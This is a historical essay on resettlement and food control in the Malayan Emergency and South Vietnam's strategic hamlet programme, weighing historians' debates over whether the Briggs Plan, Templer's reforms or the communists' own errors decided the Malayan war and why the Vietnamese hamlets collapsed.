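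Everyone carried an identity card, issued when the government registered the population in 1948 and 1949. The card tied a person to a place and later to a shop, because shopkeepers could sell restricted food only to customers with cards. Each village had a police post, with special constables helping at first. Villagers trained as home guards and gradually took over. By 1955 about a quarter of the New Villages were responsible for their own defence.

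Guarding so many people took a very large force. At the height of the war, the government had up to 40,000 soldiers, 67,000 police and 250,000 home guards, against 7,000 to 8,000 guerrillas. This force outnumbered the guerrillas by nearly fifty to one, although most of its members were home guards.

Food still got out. Tan describes an old woman who walked through a checkpoint every day with two buckets of pig swill hanging from a bamboo pole. Policemen put their hands in the swill each time and found nothing. After a month they discovered rice inside the pole. Soldiers near Kluang took apart a nine-year-old boy's bicycle and found rice and antibiotics in the frame. Tappers hid rice under latex, and men who emptied the latrines used buckets with false bottoms. People who lived beside the fence could leave a parcel there after dark.

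The courts punished smugglers severely, and sometimes people who may not have been smuggling. Phang Seng, a farmer in Johore, got three years in prison for carrying 227 grams of uncooked rice at the gate without a permit. He said the rice was for two of his sick children, and that he couldn't explain this to the guard because he spoke no Malay. A 70-year-old man got five years for giving guerrillas food. Wong Pan Sing, a rubber tapper in Selangor, got ten years for carrying nearly 15 kilograms of rice along with sugar, cigarettes and medicine. Guerrillas had given him the money and threatened to kill him if he didn't buy the supplies.

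Briggs hoped to give villagers an excuse for refusing the guerrillas, but Wong's case shows its limits. A tapper could tell the guerrillas that the guards searched everyone, and Komer believed that people came to value this excuse in time. Tappers still worked outside the fence, often alone, where guerrillas could find them. In Kedah, three guerrillas killed a villager who refused to buy them food. Someone who took such a threat seriously had to choose between a long prison sentence and a real chance of death.

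The searches led to abuse. Officially, only women were supposed to search women, but Tan reports that some policemen strip-searched girls and molested them on the pretext of looking for food. Resettlement also deprived many people of a good income and separated some from their families.

### Cutting off the rice

Fencing in villages did much less to isolate the insurgents if villagers could buy as much food as they liked. *Resettlement and Food Control in Malaya*, a RAND study (Sunderland, 1964), treats resettlement and food control as parts of a single effort. Briggs imposed food controls across the country in June 1951, once there were enough settlements and policemen to enforce them. State and district committees could tighten or loosen them.

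Where controls were tightest, the authorities rationed certain foods. Some households could keep no more than a week's supply of rice. Shopkeepers could keep only limited stocks and had to record every customer and purchase. They punctured tins when they sold them so the food would spoil unless it was eaten soon. Anyone who moved food by road needed a permit, and lorries could stop only in certain places, which made it harder to supply small villages. The restrictions also covered medicines, bandages, cloth, torch batteries, paper and typewriters.

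The most thorough measure was central cooking. The government stored all of a village's rice and cooked it in a communal kitchen under police supervision. In Malaya's climate cooked rice goes bad within twenty-four hours, so it was almost useless to a guerrilla several days' walk away. But the kitchens needed a lot of labour and supervision, and according to Komer the authorities used them in only a few, widely separated places.

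Some food still got past the ordinary controls, and a guerrilla could live on a handful of rice a day. So from about 1953 the army organised its main operations around cutting off food. By July 1953 it had carried out 77 such operations in Negri Sembilan alone. The method developed over several years, and a large operation eventually went roughly as follows.

1. The police and army spent weeks or months gathering information about the suppliers in one district. They planned and rehearsed in secret. The district had to be small enough for the available troops to seal, but large enough for the guerrillas to have trouble finding food elsewhere.
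2. Troops moved out before dawn and surrounded every village in the area. Police arrested known helpers and confiscated stocks above the permitted amount. They cut rations, sometimes to subsistence level, and searched every person and vehicle leaving a village.
3. Patrols went into the jungle to find food dumps, destroy gardens and keep the guerrillas moving. Others waited in ambush along the routes to the villages.
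4. As guerrillas grew hungry they took more risks, and soldiers killed or captured some of them. Others surrendered and told the police about their comrades, which helped troops to find the local MCP committee. When that committee collapsed, most of the troops moved to another district.

Carrying food to the jungle exposed the Min Yuen as well. Suppliers took it from a village to the edge of the jungle, and others carried it to camps deeper inside. A party big enough to carry weeks of food for a unit left tracks and was more likely to meet a patrol.

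Guerrillas could hide six to eight weeks' supply of food, so a shorter operation might end before they went hungry. This probably helps to explain why Briggs's early attempts to clear districts achieved so little.

Operation Ginger, a long food-denial operation in Perak, lasted fifteen months in 1958 and 1959. It used five infantry battalions, artillery, armoured cars, engineers and a Special Air Service unit. With 1,899 police, home guards and others, the force came to more than 4,200 people. Very little happened for about three months. Over the next twelve, 222 guerrillas died, surrendered or were captured, about one for every nineteen people on the government side. Hunger was only one cause of these losses. Malaya was independent by then, the government was offering amnesties, and in 1958 the MCP decided to demobilise much of its force on the Thai border.

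Evidence from the guerrillas suggests that hunger mattered. Komer reports that none of those who surrendered in 1949–51 gave hunger as their reason, while 29 percent of those who surrendered in January and February 1955 did. The share who mentioned hopelessness rose from 21 to 36 percent. The surrendered guerrillas were talking to captors known to be interested in food, so the percentages may be somewhat inflated. Papers that the British recovered from the communists are harder to dismiss, because the communists were writing to each other. Tan quotes one saying that food shortages had prevented the guerrillas from concentrating large numbers of troops. The papers also warned fighters against quarrelling at meals and stealing one another's food, and recommended teaching self-restraint to people with big appetites. Sunderland likewise says that hunger combined with military pressure damaged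 the guerrillas' will to fight.

Komer reports the view that "food denial" was too strong a name for the policy, since it was almost impossible to keep all food from guerrillas over a large area. The controls worked mainly by making food more dangerous for them to collect.

### Templer and the white areas

Guerrillas ambushed and killed Gurney on 6 October 1951, and Briggs left Malaya in early December. In February 1952 General Sir Gerald Templer took over both jobs. As High Commissioner and Director of Operations, he could give orders to the civil service as well as the army, which Briggs had never been able to do.

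One of Templer's first important acts was a collective punishment, though he is famous for saying that the answer lay in the "hearts and minds" of the people. On 25 March 1952 guerrillas near the town of Tanjong Malim, in Perak, ambushed a party going to repair a waterworks and killed twelve people. No one in the town would say who had done it. Templer put its 20,000 inhabitants under curfew for 22 hours a day, closed the schools, stopped the buses, cut the rice ration and banned people from leaving. He then sent a questionnaire to the head of every household. Officials took the answers to Kuala Lumpur in sealed boxes, and Templer opened them in front of representatives of the town.

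According to Tan, the replies led to the death of the local guerrilla leader and the detention of 30 Chinese shopkeepers, after which Templer lifted the restrictions. The questionnaires were a clever way to protect informers, because every household had to return one and the guerrillas could not tell who had written anything useful. The questionnaires would have protected informers equally well without the curfew and the cut in rations, which also punished people who knew nothing.

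Templer's government worked harder to provide the conditions in the New Villages that Briggs had promised but often failed to deliver. Schools, clinics, community halls and visiting medical teams gradually reached more villages. Land remained a problem because the states still controlled titles. In May 1952 the government passed a law for elected village councils, and by 1955 more than half the villages had them, with an average turnout of 75 percent. Standing for election was dangerous. In Yong Peng, in Johore, attackers hacked off the arms of two councillors, and some people who won seats fled to Singapore.

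Templer also oversaw a law of September 1952 that gave federal citizenship to 50 to 60 percent of Malaya's Chinese and Indians. Citizenship gave many villagers a stake in the country's politics as it moved towards independence. It also protected families who had lived under the threat of deportation to China, because the government could no longer deport them.

He was more cautious with the aboriginal people, the Orang Asli. The authorities had moved some of them into settlements, where many died of disease. From 1952 the police built forts in the deep jungle instead and brought protection and services to them there.

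The most important change to the controls came in 1953, when the government began to declare "white areas", where it lifted the curfew, rationing and most other restrictions. A district qualified only if it had few or no guerrillas left and its people had shown that they would inform on any who remained. Places where guerrillas were still active were "black areas", and the government ran its large operations to cut off their food there. Each time it declared a new white area, it could move troops and police from there to the next black area.

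This gave villagers a reason to help whether or not they liked the government. It resembled the conditional aid that Charles Wolf later recommended. It also put pressure on whole communities, because searches and rationing continued in a village if even a few families still fed the guerrillas.

As more districts turned white, the guards and fences gradually disappeared. Komer notes that almost none of the villagers moved back to their old land, and takes this as a sign that they had come to prefer the New Villages. Some surely had, since few squatter settlements had a school or a clinic. But after several years, many villagers also had jobs and houses there and little to return to. Tan found that former inmates stayed suspicious of strangers long after the wire came down, and often quarrelled with newcomers.

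## Did resettlement decide the war in Malaya?

Guerrilla attacks in Malaya fell by about four-fifths between the end of 1951 and early 1953. By then the government had resettled most of the squatters, Templer had taken charge, and the MCP had told its fighters to attack less. These changes came so close together that no one can separate their effects using the monthly figures, and historians still argue about which mattered most.

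Since 1995 the historian Karl Hack has argued that resettlement under Briggs turned the war between the summers of 1951 and 1952, before Templer's reforms could have had much effect. He means that the government's position began to improve in a way the guerrillas could no longer reverse, although they were still attacking. In 1964 Sunderland had already attributed the government's success to resettlement and food control. Hack added a date for the turning point and the argument that resettlement forced the MCP to change its strategy in October 1951.

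Many specialists on counterinsurgency now accept this. In 2017 David Ucko and Jason Fritz wrote of a loose consensus that the war had turned by 1951 or 1952, largely because of the Briggs Plan. But they cited Hack for it, as did RAND's 2013 case study of Malaya, so the consensus rests on fewer independent studies than it seems. In April 2025 the political scientist Richard Stubbs disputed it in *Debating the Malayan Emergency*, arguing that resettlement was barely working in 1951 and that the MCP changed course mainly because its own violence had turned people against it. Hack does not appear to have published a reply.

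### The October 1951 Resolutions

The MCP had already changed its strategy once. In December 1948 it planned to concentrate its forces, set up liberated areas in the north and south, and eventually surround the towns. But a regiment it formed in Kelantan, in the north-east, outran its supplies and went hungry, so in November 1949 the party adopted a slower plan. Each state would build up hidden stores until it could support a force of more than a hundred fighters, which would then attack remote police posts. Both plans needed food in bulk, which squatters at the edge of the jungle could provide but tappers smuggling rice past a guard could not.

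After a two-month review in August and September 1951, the party's Central Committee put off the liberated areas indefinitely and prepared for a long war. Its new orders, the October 1951 Resolutions, told party members to:

- operate in smaller units that were easier to feed, and attack mainly soldiers and police
- grow more food deep in the jungle, with more help from the Orang Asli
- stop slashing rubber trees, destroying identity cards and doing other things that harmed ordinary people's livelihoods
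- do more political work in the towns and trade unions
- stop automatically attacking junior officials of the Malayan Chinese Association (MCA), an anti-communist party that worked with the government.

According to Hack's *Extracting Counterinsurgency lessons* (2009), the committee also moved about a fifth of the guerrillas, some 1,600 people, into armed units that supported the Min Yuen. The committee had not given up on winning by force. The catalogue entry for a Colonial Office file of 1951–53, *Functions and activities of the Malayan Communists Party (MCP)*, describes the reduction in terrorism as temporary and the party's main task as expanding its mass organisations.

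The orders took months to reach units scattered through the jungle. The historian Simon Smith doubts they arrived soon enough to explain the fall in attacks during 1952, but the party's state committees had them by May and were acting on them. Guerrillas slashed 70,000 rubber trees in January 1952 and fewer than 1,000 in September. Their average strength fell from 7,292 in 1951 to 5,765 in 1952. Hack also reports that they lost three people for every casualty on the government side in 1951, and six in 1952.

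All three figures would look much the same if the guerrillas had simply obeyed orders. Slashing no more trees and attacking less often, as ordered, would have reduced both tree damage and casualties. The fall in strength, about 1,500, is close to the number of fighters the party planned to transfer, though it isn't clear whether the British still counted them as guerrillas after the transfer. The figures are good evidence that the Resolutions mattered, but they don't help much to explain why the party adopted them, which is where Hack and Stubbs disagree most.

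### How secure were the settlements?

On 4 June 1951 Gurney and Briggs reported to London that the Emergency was approaching a turning point. They said more information was coming in, more guerrillas were surrendering, and control of the population in the south was good enough to start strict food rationing. Hack relies on reports like this one. He adds that by the time Briggs left in December, the government had appointed more than 200 assistant resettlement officers, and its patrols were finding more guerrillas and killing more of them for each man lost.

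Stubbs answers with evidence about the settlements. At the end of 1952, more than a year after the Resolutions, only 17 of the 180 New Villages that needed perimeter lighting had it. The high fencing that later surrounded many villages was still scarce. During 1951 the police could not train recruits fast enough to guard the new settlements, and their commissioner called the lack of leadership, supervision and training dangerous. Such a force would have struggled to search everyone at the gate every morning, let alone watch an unlit fence all night.

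For his 1960s study of resettlement in Malaya, John Humphrey interviewed people in nine New Villages and received questionnaires from more than 2,000 villagers. He found that in early 1952 the government was still ignoring signs of decay in the settlements. Conditions improved only later that year, when officials began to pay more attention to how people lived than to how many they had moved. He called the effect startling. Humphrey's findings support those of Anthony Short, the official historian, but the two accounts are not entirely independent because Humphrey had spent nine months as Short's research assistant.

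Briggs's own assessment fits Hack's argument less well. In November 1951, as he prepared to leave, Briggs wrote that at the current rate the population's morale would fall below the danger point before his plan could take effect. He may have been exaggerating to get more help from London, but he plainly did not think the plan had already worked.

Hack and Short had argued about this in an exchange of letters 25 years before Stubbs's article (Short and Hack, 2000, *Correspondence*). Short asked how secure the settlements really were at the end of 1951, and whether they had stopped supplying the guerrillas with food, intelligence and recruits. Hack replied that, whatever its deficiencies, resettlement was best judged by how the guerrillas and the rural Chinese reacted to it.

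Hack has a point, because a half-finished fence might let through plenty of small parcels and still make it too risky to collect sacks of rice for a hundred men. The MCP's plans could therefore fail well before any guerrilla starved. But Hack's case then depends on showing that the MCP changed its strategy in response to resettlement.

### Why did the MCP change its strategy?

Hack's best-known source is Chin Peng, the party's secretary-general throughout the Emergency. In February 1999 he answered historians' questions at a workshop in Canberra, with Hack, Short and Stubbs present. He said that the party had found it increasingly hard to get supplies and that its campaign against resettlement had failed. In his 2003 memoirs, he wrote that the fences, floodlights, searches and restrictions of 1951 had brought the party to a crisis of survival.

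Few villages had floodlights in 1951, so Chin Peng must have been describing some later conditions as well. Stubbs also suspects him of exaggerating the threat from resettlement to cover his own mistakes. Party members Lam Swee and Siew Lau had criticised the party's leaders before the Resolutions, and Siew Lau had called the leaders' use of violence counterproductive. Chin Peng was reluctant to discuss either man in Canberra. But he concedes in his memoirs that the party's military approach from 1948 to 1951 had been completely wrong, and he is unlikely to have written that if he were trying to shift all the blame onto the British.

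Interviews with guerrillas who surrendered are harder for Hack to explain. Of the nearly 250 who surrendered in 1950 and 1951, more than half said they disliked the party's policies, and more than 40 percent cited quarrels within the organisation or a sense of hopelessness. As Komer had reported, none gave hunger as the reason. Food was also available outside the resettled areas. In November 1951, the authorities raided shops in the town of Tras and found about $50,000 worth of stored rice.

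The interviews make it unlikely that many guerrillas were starving when the party drew up the Resolutions. They are weaker evidence of what worried the party's leaders. An ordinary guerrilla could get enough to eat each day while his state committee failed to build up the stores it needed for bigger attacks, and he probably would not have known. Resettlement may also have been why some guerrillas felt hopeless.

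British intelligence reports attributed the party's change of course mainly to the Briggs Plan. Stubbs doubts that British intelligence knew enough to say so. He cites the intelligence historian Roger Arditti, who found that Special Branch, the police intelligence service, had too few Chinese-speaking officers and little presence among the Chinese. The head of British security intelligence in the Far East admitted that nobody had penetrated the MCP at a high level. This is a good reason to distrust what officials believed in 1951 about the party's thinking, but a weaker objection to later assessments, because by the end of 1952 the British had a copy of the Resolutions and could read the party's reasons.

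Historians who have read the party's documents emphasise different parts of them. In his reply to Short, Hack pointed to passages in which the leaders expected existing and planned resettlement to cause supply problems, and told the MNLA not to resist it to the last. Marc Opper emphasises the party's warning that "leftist" excesses were the greatest threat to the revolution. The guerrillas had burned buses, confiscated identity cards, slashed the rubber trees that tappers depended on for their living, and killed villagers who would not co-operate.

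According to Stubbs, most specialists who read Chinese and know the MCP well agree with Opper about the main cause. One of the earliest, the political scientist Lucian Pye, interviewed 60 surrendered guerrillas in 1952 and 1953. He concluded that the Min Yuen's leaders had complained that the army's indiscriminate attacks were making even their routine work difficult. The MCP had also declared the Briggs Plan a failure in a document from June 1951. That may have been bravado meant for the ranks, but it fits badly with the idea that resettlement had already put the leadership in crisis.

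These explanations partly overlap. Guerrillas destroyed identity cards because the cards helped the government control people, and they killed some villagers for co-operating with resettlement. Resettlement could therefore reduce support for the party by provoking it into attacking the people it needed, even where the fences didn't fully separate guerrillas from villagers. But in 1949, before Briggs arrived, the MCP had already adopted a policy of using violence to make people support it, so his plan can't explain all of the party's violence.

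Fear of losing supplies and fear of losing support probably both led to the Resolutions, and the evidence does not show which mattered more. But it does count against the strongest version of Hack's argument, that resettlement had already cut the guerrillas off from their suppliers by the autumn of 1951.

### How much credit does Templer deserve?

Kumar Ramakrishna, a historian of British propaganda in Malaya, argues that Templer restored officials' morale and won the trust of many rural Chinese through both his words and his actions. Smith describes the Briggs Plan as stalled until Templer's "hearts and minds" approach revived it. Hack thinks historians have given Templer too much credit. In his view, Britain's position was already improving when Templer arrived, and Gurney, or any general Britain was likely to have sent instead, would probably have succeeded too.

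Humphrey's evidence about the settlements supports giving Templer credit, because they improved markedly only in the second half of 1952, when he had been in charge for several months. But officials may have been ready to improve them anyway. The day before guerrillas killed him, Gurney said the emphasis in resettlement might soon move from quantity to quality. With most of the squatters already moved, any successor would have had more staff and money to spend on the villages.

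Hack credits Templer with important changes in intelligence and policing. Templer made Special Branch independent of the criminal investigation department, gave it its own training school and sent army as well as police officers there. He also oversaw police retraining. These reforms probably helped the long food-denial operations of the mid-1950s, which depended on informers. But they came too late to affect the MCP's decisions of October 1951.

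Templer would probably have thought it rather artificial to set him against Briggs. He told one interviewer that he had swallowed the Briggs Plan "hook, line and sinker", and in a 1972 interview with Stubbs he acknowledged his debt to Briggs.

Hack's position is more moderate than the phrase "turning the tide" suggests. In *Setting the Record Straight on Malayan Counterinsurgency Strategy*, Manea (2011) asked him what had broken the insurgency, and he refused to name a single cause. He compared counterinsurgency to making tea, where leaving out a step or doing the steps in the wrong order ruins the result. He said the army had to break up the large guerrilla units of 1948 and 1949 before resettlement was practical, and some early settlements were disasters. The government then had to protect villagers before it could win them over, because guerrillas killed people who worked with officials.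 He added that most resettled people were still struggling to find work or replant their gardens in 1951 and early 1952, and that the move had arguably traumatised them.

Stubbs could accept most of that. He agrees that the Briggs Plan was important, and Hack agrees that Templer improved it. They disagree about whether the government was already on course to win by the middle of 1952. Hack thinks it was, because the guerrillas never regained what they had lost. Stubbs thinks the result still depended on later reforms and a good deal of luck. They are partly arguing about what would have happened if the government had stopped improving the settlements in 1952, which historians can't determine from documents.

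### What the archives leave out

The two sides have also read different papers. Hack's account of 1950 and 1951 draws heavily on files in London. Most of the papers that Malaya's government sent there came from the offices of its most senior officials, who knew what was happening across the country but wanted to reassure ministers that the plan was working. Their reports are more reliable on the number of settlements and policemen than on what happened at the settlement gates.

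Short had access to the Malayan government's secret papers. Humphrey, Tan and others used departmental or district files in Malaysia and talked to villagers, and they found the floods, missing wire and untrained guards that senior officials had played down. Local files are also biased, because a town planner is more likely to write to headquarters when a site floods than when it stays dry. People recalling a forced move many years later may also remember the worst parts most clearly. These sources establish that bad settlements were common, but they are less useful for judging whether the guerrillas still found it harder to get supplies.

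Both sides used more than one kind of source. Hack's *The Malayan Emergency* (2022) also draws on oral history, recent memoirs and archives in Asia. In 2000 Hack complained that Short relied too much on the British point of view and neglected Asian evidence, above all the MCP's documents, and Stubbs now makes a similar complaint about Hack.

Stubbs and Hack both have a stake in this debate. Stubbs's 1989 book *Hearts and Minds in Guerrilla Warfare* was one of the earlier accounts to emphasise the political and social side of the campaign, and in the 1970s he wrote about the Korean War boom. He thanks Ramakrishna and Opper for comments on an article that relies on their work. Hack co-edited the record of the Canberra workshop, and in 2012 he wrote that he hoped his interpretation would one day become the new orthodoxy. Because both men have spent decades on this argument, their concessions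 are the most useful evidence. Hack accepts that attacks were still frequent when Briggs left, and Stubbs accepts that the plan made a real difference in the end.

### Malaya's other advantages

The Korean War broke out in June 1950, the month large-scale resettlement began. Rubber prices quadrupled and tin prices doubled. The boom nearly doubled the government's revenue and brought almost full employment at higher wages, which gave young men a better alternative to joining the insurgents. It also gave rubber and tin companies enough profit to house their workers behind fences. Prices fell in 1953, but rubber recovered in the second half of the decade.

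The boom did not end the government's money worries, which fill official papers from 1950 and 1951. Briggs had planned resettlement before he knew the money was coming, but the boom paid for much of it, so the two are not really competing explanations. The boom may also help explain how such a leaky programme could succeed, since in Zhukov's model a richer government can win while leaving more civilians within the rebels' reach.

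The guerrillas' support was also unusually narrow. About 90 percent of the MNLA was Chinese, in a country where Malays were the largest group. Opper, in *People's Wars in China, Malaya, and Vietnam*, argues that final victory in civil wars depends on how broad a coalition of social groups each side builds, and that insurgents with a broad coalition can recover from a military defeat. The MCP did try to recruit Malays and Indians, and a Malay regiment fought in the state of Pahang, but most Malays stayed hostile and many joined the police.

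The party also faced determined Chinese opponents. Members of the MCA helped the government decide which detainees to release and did welfare work in the New Villages. Guerrillas killed about 300 MCA members during the Emergency. Hack gives great weight to such local allies when he compares Malaya with other British campaigns. Britain found them in Malaya and Kenya, where it won, but not in Palestine or Aden, where it lost.

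The guerrillas got little help from abroad, so they could not easily replace what they lost inside Malaya. That made Malaya a favourable place to try separating them from the population, and success there is weak evidence that the same measures would work against rebels with a foreign backer.

The MCP was also badly led. Its secretary-general until 1947, Lai Tek, turned out to have worked for French, British and Japanese intelligence. By then the Japanese and the British had killed, arrested or deported many of the party's other senior members, and it chose Chin Peng, aged 23, to replace Lai Tek. The government declared the Emergency sooner than the party expected, and the party's state committees had to fight almost separately for several months. Humphrey thought the MCP's own failings did more than British efforts to decide the war. The historian Michael Stenson went further and argued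 that such a disorganised revolt was bound to fail.

Britain also offered much of what the party was fighting for. It had promised self-government before Briggs arrived, though it wanted to hand over power to a government that represented all the main communities. In early 1952 the MCA formed an alliance with the main Malay party to contest elections in Kuala Lumpur. The alliance won the national election of 1955 and led Malaya to independence two years later. Independence came too late to explain the fall in attacks during 1952, but it took away the remaining guerrillas' best argument, and many more of them surrendered from 1957.

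Stubbs proposes that the Briggs Plan was one of several conditions necessary for victory, along with the Communist party's weakness, the boom, Templer's reforms, strong political parties and independence. In his account, none was enough alone, and they produced victory together, in that order. He is clearly right that resettlement alone was not enough. Attacks stayed near their peak throughout 1951 while the government moved most of the squatters, and the war went on for more than eight years afterwards.

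It is harder to show that resettlement was necessary, because we can't observe a Malaya without it. The best reason to think it was is that the government's most successful later methods depended on it. Troops could cut off a district's food only when they knew where people lived and where the rice was, and officials could lift restrictions as a reward only in settled communities. Still, the MCP had little support outside one community, no foreign supplies and inexperienced leaders. A government with plenty of money and strong local allies might have beaten it without moving half a million people, though probably more slowly.

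## What did the strategic hamlets achieve in Vietnam?

South Vietnam's government was moving farmers into guarded settlements before advisers from Malaya arrived. The French had tried to create secure zones late in their war against the Viet Minh, the communist-led independence movement. Ngo Dinh Diem, who led South Vietnam from 1954, followed with schemes of his own. In 1959 he launched the agrovilles, new rural towns of 300 to 500 families each. He hoped they would protect farmers, give them schools and services, and keep the Vietcong from controlling key places.

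The agrovilles were unpopular. The Pentagon Papers' *Strategic Hamlet Program, 1961-63*, a chapter of the US Defense Department's secret history of the war, lists the farmers' complaints, including dishonest officials, long journeys to the fields, and separation from ancestral homes and family graves. Psywarrior's *PSYOP of the Strategic Hamlet* describes how farmers also had to build the towns in unpaid labour gangs. The Vietcong exploited this anger, and by 1960 Diem had slowed the scheme. His officials then tried smaller "agro-hamlets" of about 100 families, closer to the fields, and fitted the building work around planting and harvest. By the end of 1961 the agro-hamlets had become the model for a much larger programme.

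### What Thompson advised

Robert Thompson, a British civil servant who had been permanent secretary for defence in Malaya, headed the advisory mission that Britain set up in Saigon in September 1961. On 11 November he sent Diem a plan for the Mekong Delta, the rice country south of Saigon. He wanted to win people's loyalty rather than kill insurgents, and to begin in populous areas with relatively few Vietcong troops. The army would clear an area and stay while villagers organised their own defence. Police, rather than soldiers, would provide most of the protection, because Thompson thought they could build a closer relationship with villagers.

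He proposed "strategic hamlets" for safer areas, where they would need only light guards. He wanted "defended hamlets" for areas where the Vietcong had more influence, particularly along the Cambodian border, and these would involve stronger guards and more relocation.

American military advisers disliked the plan. Their commander, General Lionel McGarr, wanted to start by attacking War Zone D, a Vietcong base in the jungle north-east of Saigon. He thought it unrealistic to rely on police as Malaya had, and he did not expect the Vietcong to wait while a gradual plan took effect. Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, wanted quick results in a single province. Diem offered Binh Duong, which lay between two Vietcong strongholds and where the government controlled only 10 of 46 villages. Thompson had recommended nearly the opposite kind of place. The Americans accepted Diem's choice partly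 because they had long wanted him to produce a plan of his own.

Operation Sunrise began there on 22 March 1962. The Vietcong slipped into the jungle as the troops arrived. Officials persuaded only 70 families to move to the first hamlet, Ben Tuong, so they forced another 135 from their homes and burned the houses and many of their possessions. The American aid mission had provided $300,000 in local currency, but officials held most of it back until families showed that they would stay. The 205 families included only 120 men of fighting age. Many of the missing men had evidently joined the Vietcong, willingly or not, and their relatives now lived in the hamlet. By midsummer the operation had gathered 2,900 people into three hamlets.

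### A programme for the whole country

In February 1962 Diem set up a committee on strategic hamlets that answered to his brother and political adviser, Ngo Dinh Nhu. Diem approved Thompson's Delta plan in March, but little came of it before Nhu's programme absorbed it. *Killing the 'Vietcong'* (2010), a study of the British mission, rejects the common view that Thompson conceived the Strategic Hamlet Program, and describes his disappointment that his own plan was lost in it.

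Diem wanted a programme of his own. He needed American money but feared looking like an American puppet, and after a failed coup in 1960 he also feared his generals. If his brother and his province chiefs ran the hamlets, he could take the aid without giving power to the Americans or the army. He also had larger ambitions, and told an American visitor that the hamlets were a means "to institute basic democracy in Vietnam". The historian Philip Catton takes these ambitions seriously in *Diem's Final Failure*, which, according to Kyoto Review's *Book Review*, treats the hamlets as the last, most elaborate and most flawed of Diem's attempts to modernise the country.

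Nhu built hamlets quickly. In April 1962 the government reported 1,300 completed hamlets. By 30 September it claimed 3,225 of a planned 11,316, with 4.3 million residents, a third of the population. By these figures, Nhu was adding well over 300 hamlets a month, compared with about 29 a month in Malaya in 1951, its busiest year. In August a national plan gave first priority to the eleven provinces around Saigon, but nearly half of the hamlets on the September list were in the centre of the country. Thompson wanted to expand outwards from areas the government already held, while Nhu was building almost everywhere at once.

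Many of the "completed" hamlets had very little to defend them. The United States was to supply kits of barbed wire, light weapons and radios, but these were only beginning to arrive in February 1963. Bagley (1962), in *Memorandum From the Aide to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*, counted no more than 600 "properly conceived" hamlets out of 3,353. Bagley pointed out that villages and posts in Malaya had to be able to hold out for six to eight hours at night, until reinforcements could come at daylight, but he could not tell how South Vietnam was dealing with the same problem.

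The figure of 4.3 million also exaggerates how many people were resettled. Officials were supposed to fortify existing hamlets. According to a history of the programme excerpted by Perlego, the government forcibly relocated tens of thousands of people. Relocation was more common in the Delta, where many families lived in scattered homes beside their rice fields.

### What happened in Long An

Long An, a Delta province just south of Saigon, shows how much reports could differ from actual conditions in the hamlets. Rufus Phillips, who oversaw rural programmes for the American aid mission, thought in May 1963 that the province's officials were better than most because they planned carefully, visited villages and knew how to work with people. But he also thought they were moving too many families too quickly and not training and arming hamlet militia fast enough. In *An Evaluation of the Strategic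 Hamlet/Province Rehabilitation Program*, Phillips (1963) estimated that 30 percent of the province's hamlets deserved to count as complete, another 30 percent provided a minimum of security, and 40 percent were hamlets in name only.

Phillips blamed the central government for rewarding province chiefs according to how many hamlets they built. On one tour, he heard the interior minister praise a province chief for moving people at no expense to the government. He later learned that the chief had needed two companies of the Civil Guard, a provincial force, to stop those people from leaving.

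The Vietcong attacked Long An's hamlets in July and August. On 10 September Phillips told President Kennedy at a White House meeting, transcribed in the Miller Center's *You Both Went to the Same Country* (2023), that the province's programme was about 60 percent "wiped out". He said that in some districts the Vietcong had destroyed 13 of 15 hamlets, and frightened militiamen had handed in their weapons. Minutes earlier, a general and a diplomat just back from Vietnam had given Kennedy very different accounts of the war. Phillips thought the war was still going well in much of the country, but not in the Delta.

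On 1 November a group of generals overthrew Diem and killed him and Nhu. An American visited Long An soon afterwards and wrote an unsigned report, which the US ambassador gave to McNamara in December. The Office of the Historian's *Report on the Situation in Long An Province* compares the old claims with what remained:

- Officials had reported 219 completed hamlets. No more than 35 could still separate people from the Vietcong while offering them security and a chance to develop, and 9 of those were really parts of towns.
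- Officials had reported 147 armed militia squads. No more than 50 existed.
- The Vietcong had badly damaged 167 hamlets, and only 5 of those still had any armed militia.

One of the ruined hamlets, Hoa Phu, was within 4 kilometres of the provincial capital. Only three or four of its 130 or so families remained. According to local people, a small group of Vietcong had come and "asked" the residents to pull down their houses and cut up the fence. A platoon of the Self Defense Corps, a local government force, was within pistol range, behind a moat and barbed wire, but apparently did not come out to help. The hamlet's militia had given that platoon their weapons and dispersed. The deputy province chief, travelling with a fairly large armed escort, was reluctant to stop there even in the early afternoon.

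The report draws on direct observation of only a few hamlets and on local officials' totals for the rest. But these officials were now admitting failure, which makes their figures more believable than the earlier ones. Reports from other provinces around Saigon were similar. William Sullivan's *Memorandum for the Record* (1963) describes McNamara's meetings that December with American advisers from six critical provinces. The advisers' accounts were all discouraging and indicated "considerable falsification of data" by Diem's government.

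The coup against Diem made matters worse nationally. With no effective government to stop them, people who wanted to leave the hamlets left, and the Vietcong overran other hamlets. *Notes Prepared by the Secretary of Defense (McNamara)*, from May 1964, reports that the government controlled about 12 percent fewer villages than in September 1963, with most of the decline before the end of January. The new rulers tried to revive the programme as "New Life Hamlets", but few farmers had reason to trust it. Long An's hamlets, though, were already in ruins two months before the coup, so it cannot explain their collapse.

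### Why did the hamlets collapse?

The usual American explanation for the programme's failure was that Diem and Nhu built too many hamlets too fast, in places they could not defend. Long An supports this, since it had fewer than one real militia squad for every four hamlets. An undefended fence may slow a man carrying rice, but it can't keep out an armed band. The Pentagon Papers accept that overextension did great damage but point out that it explains the loss of particular hamlets better than the failure of the whole programme.

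Farmers' resentment might explain more. In *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs' Special Assistant*, Sullivan blamed the residents themselves for destroying a great many Delta hamlets. Troops had rounded up scattered families and made them build the new settlements. The government then put youth groups, usually from central Vietnam, in charge, and their members took over the village elders' authority. Unpaid relocation allowances were another grievance. In one Long An district that local Americans considered the best in the province, only about 8 percent of entitled families had received theirs.

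Resentment of the hamlets is hard to distinguish from fear of the Vietcong. A farmer who pulled down his house on Vietcong orders might have hated the hamlet, or might only have wanted to stay alive. The few people who stayed at Hoa Phu thought they had the Vietcong's permission. Even farmers who wanted the hamlet to survive would have needed somebody to defend it.

Some insurgents were probably inside the fences already. A strategic hamlet built around an existing community enclosed its Vietcong agents along with everyone else, and Ben Tuong's missing men had relatives there to visit. The Pentagon Papers found that the American military's criticisms of Operation Sunrise covered surveys, budgets and site preparation but not this danger. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, were reassured because the Vietcong had overrun fewer than 0.2 percent of the hamlets.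 Thompson later argued that the lack of attacks showed the Vietcong had infiltrated them. He may have been right about many hamlets, but the low number of attacks doesn't prove it, because the statistics might not distinguish a secure hamlet from one that quietly paid taxes to the Vietcong. Also, in the summer of 1963 the Vietcong still thought many hamlets in Long An worth attacking.

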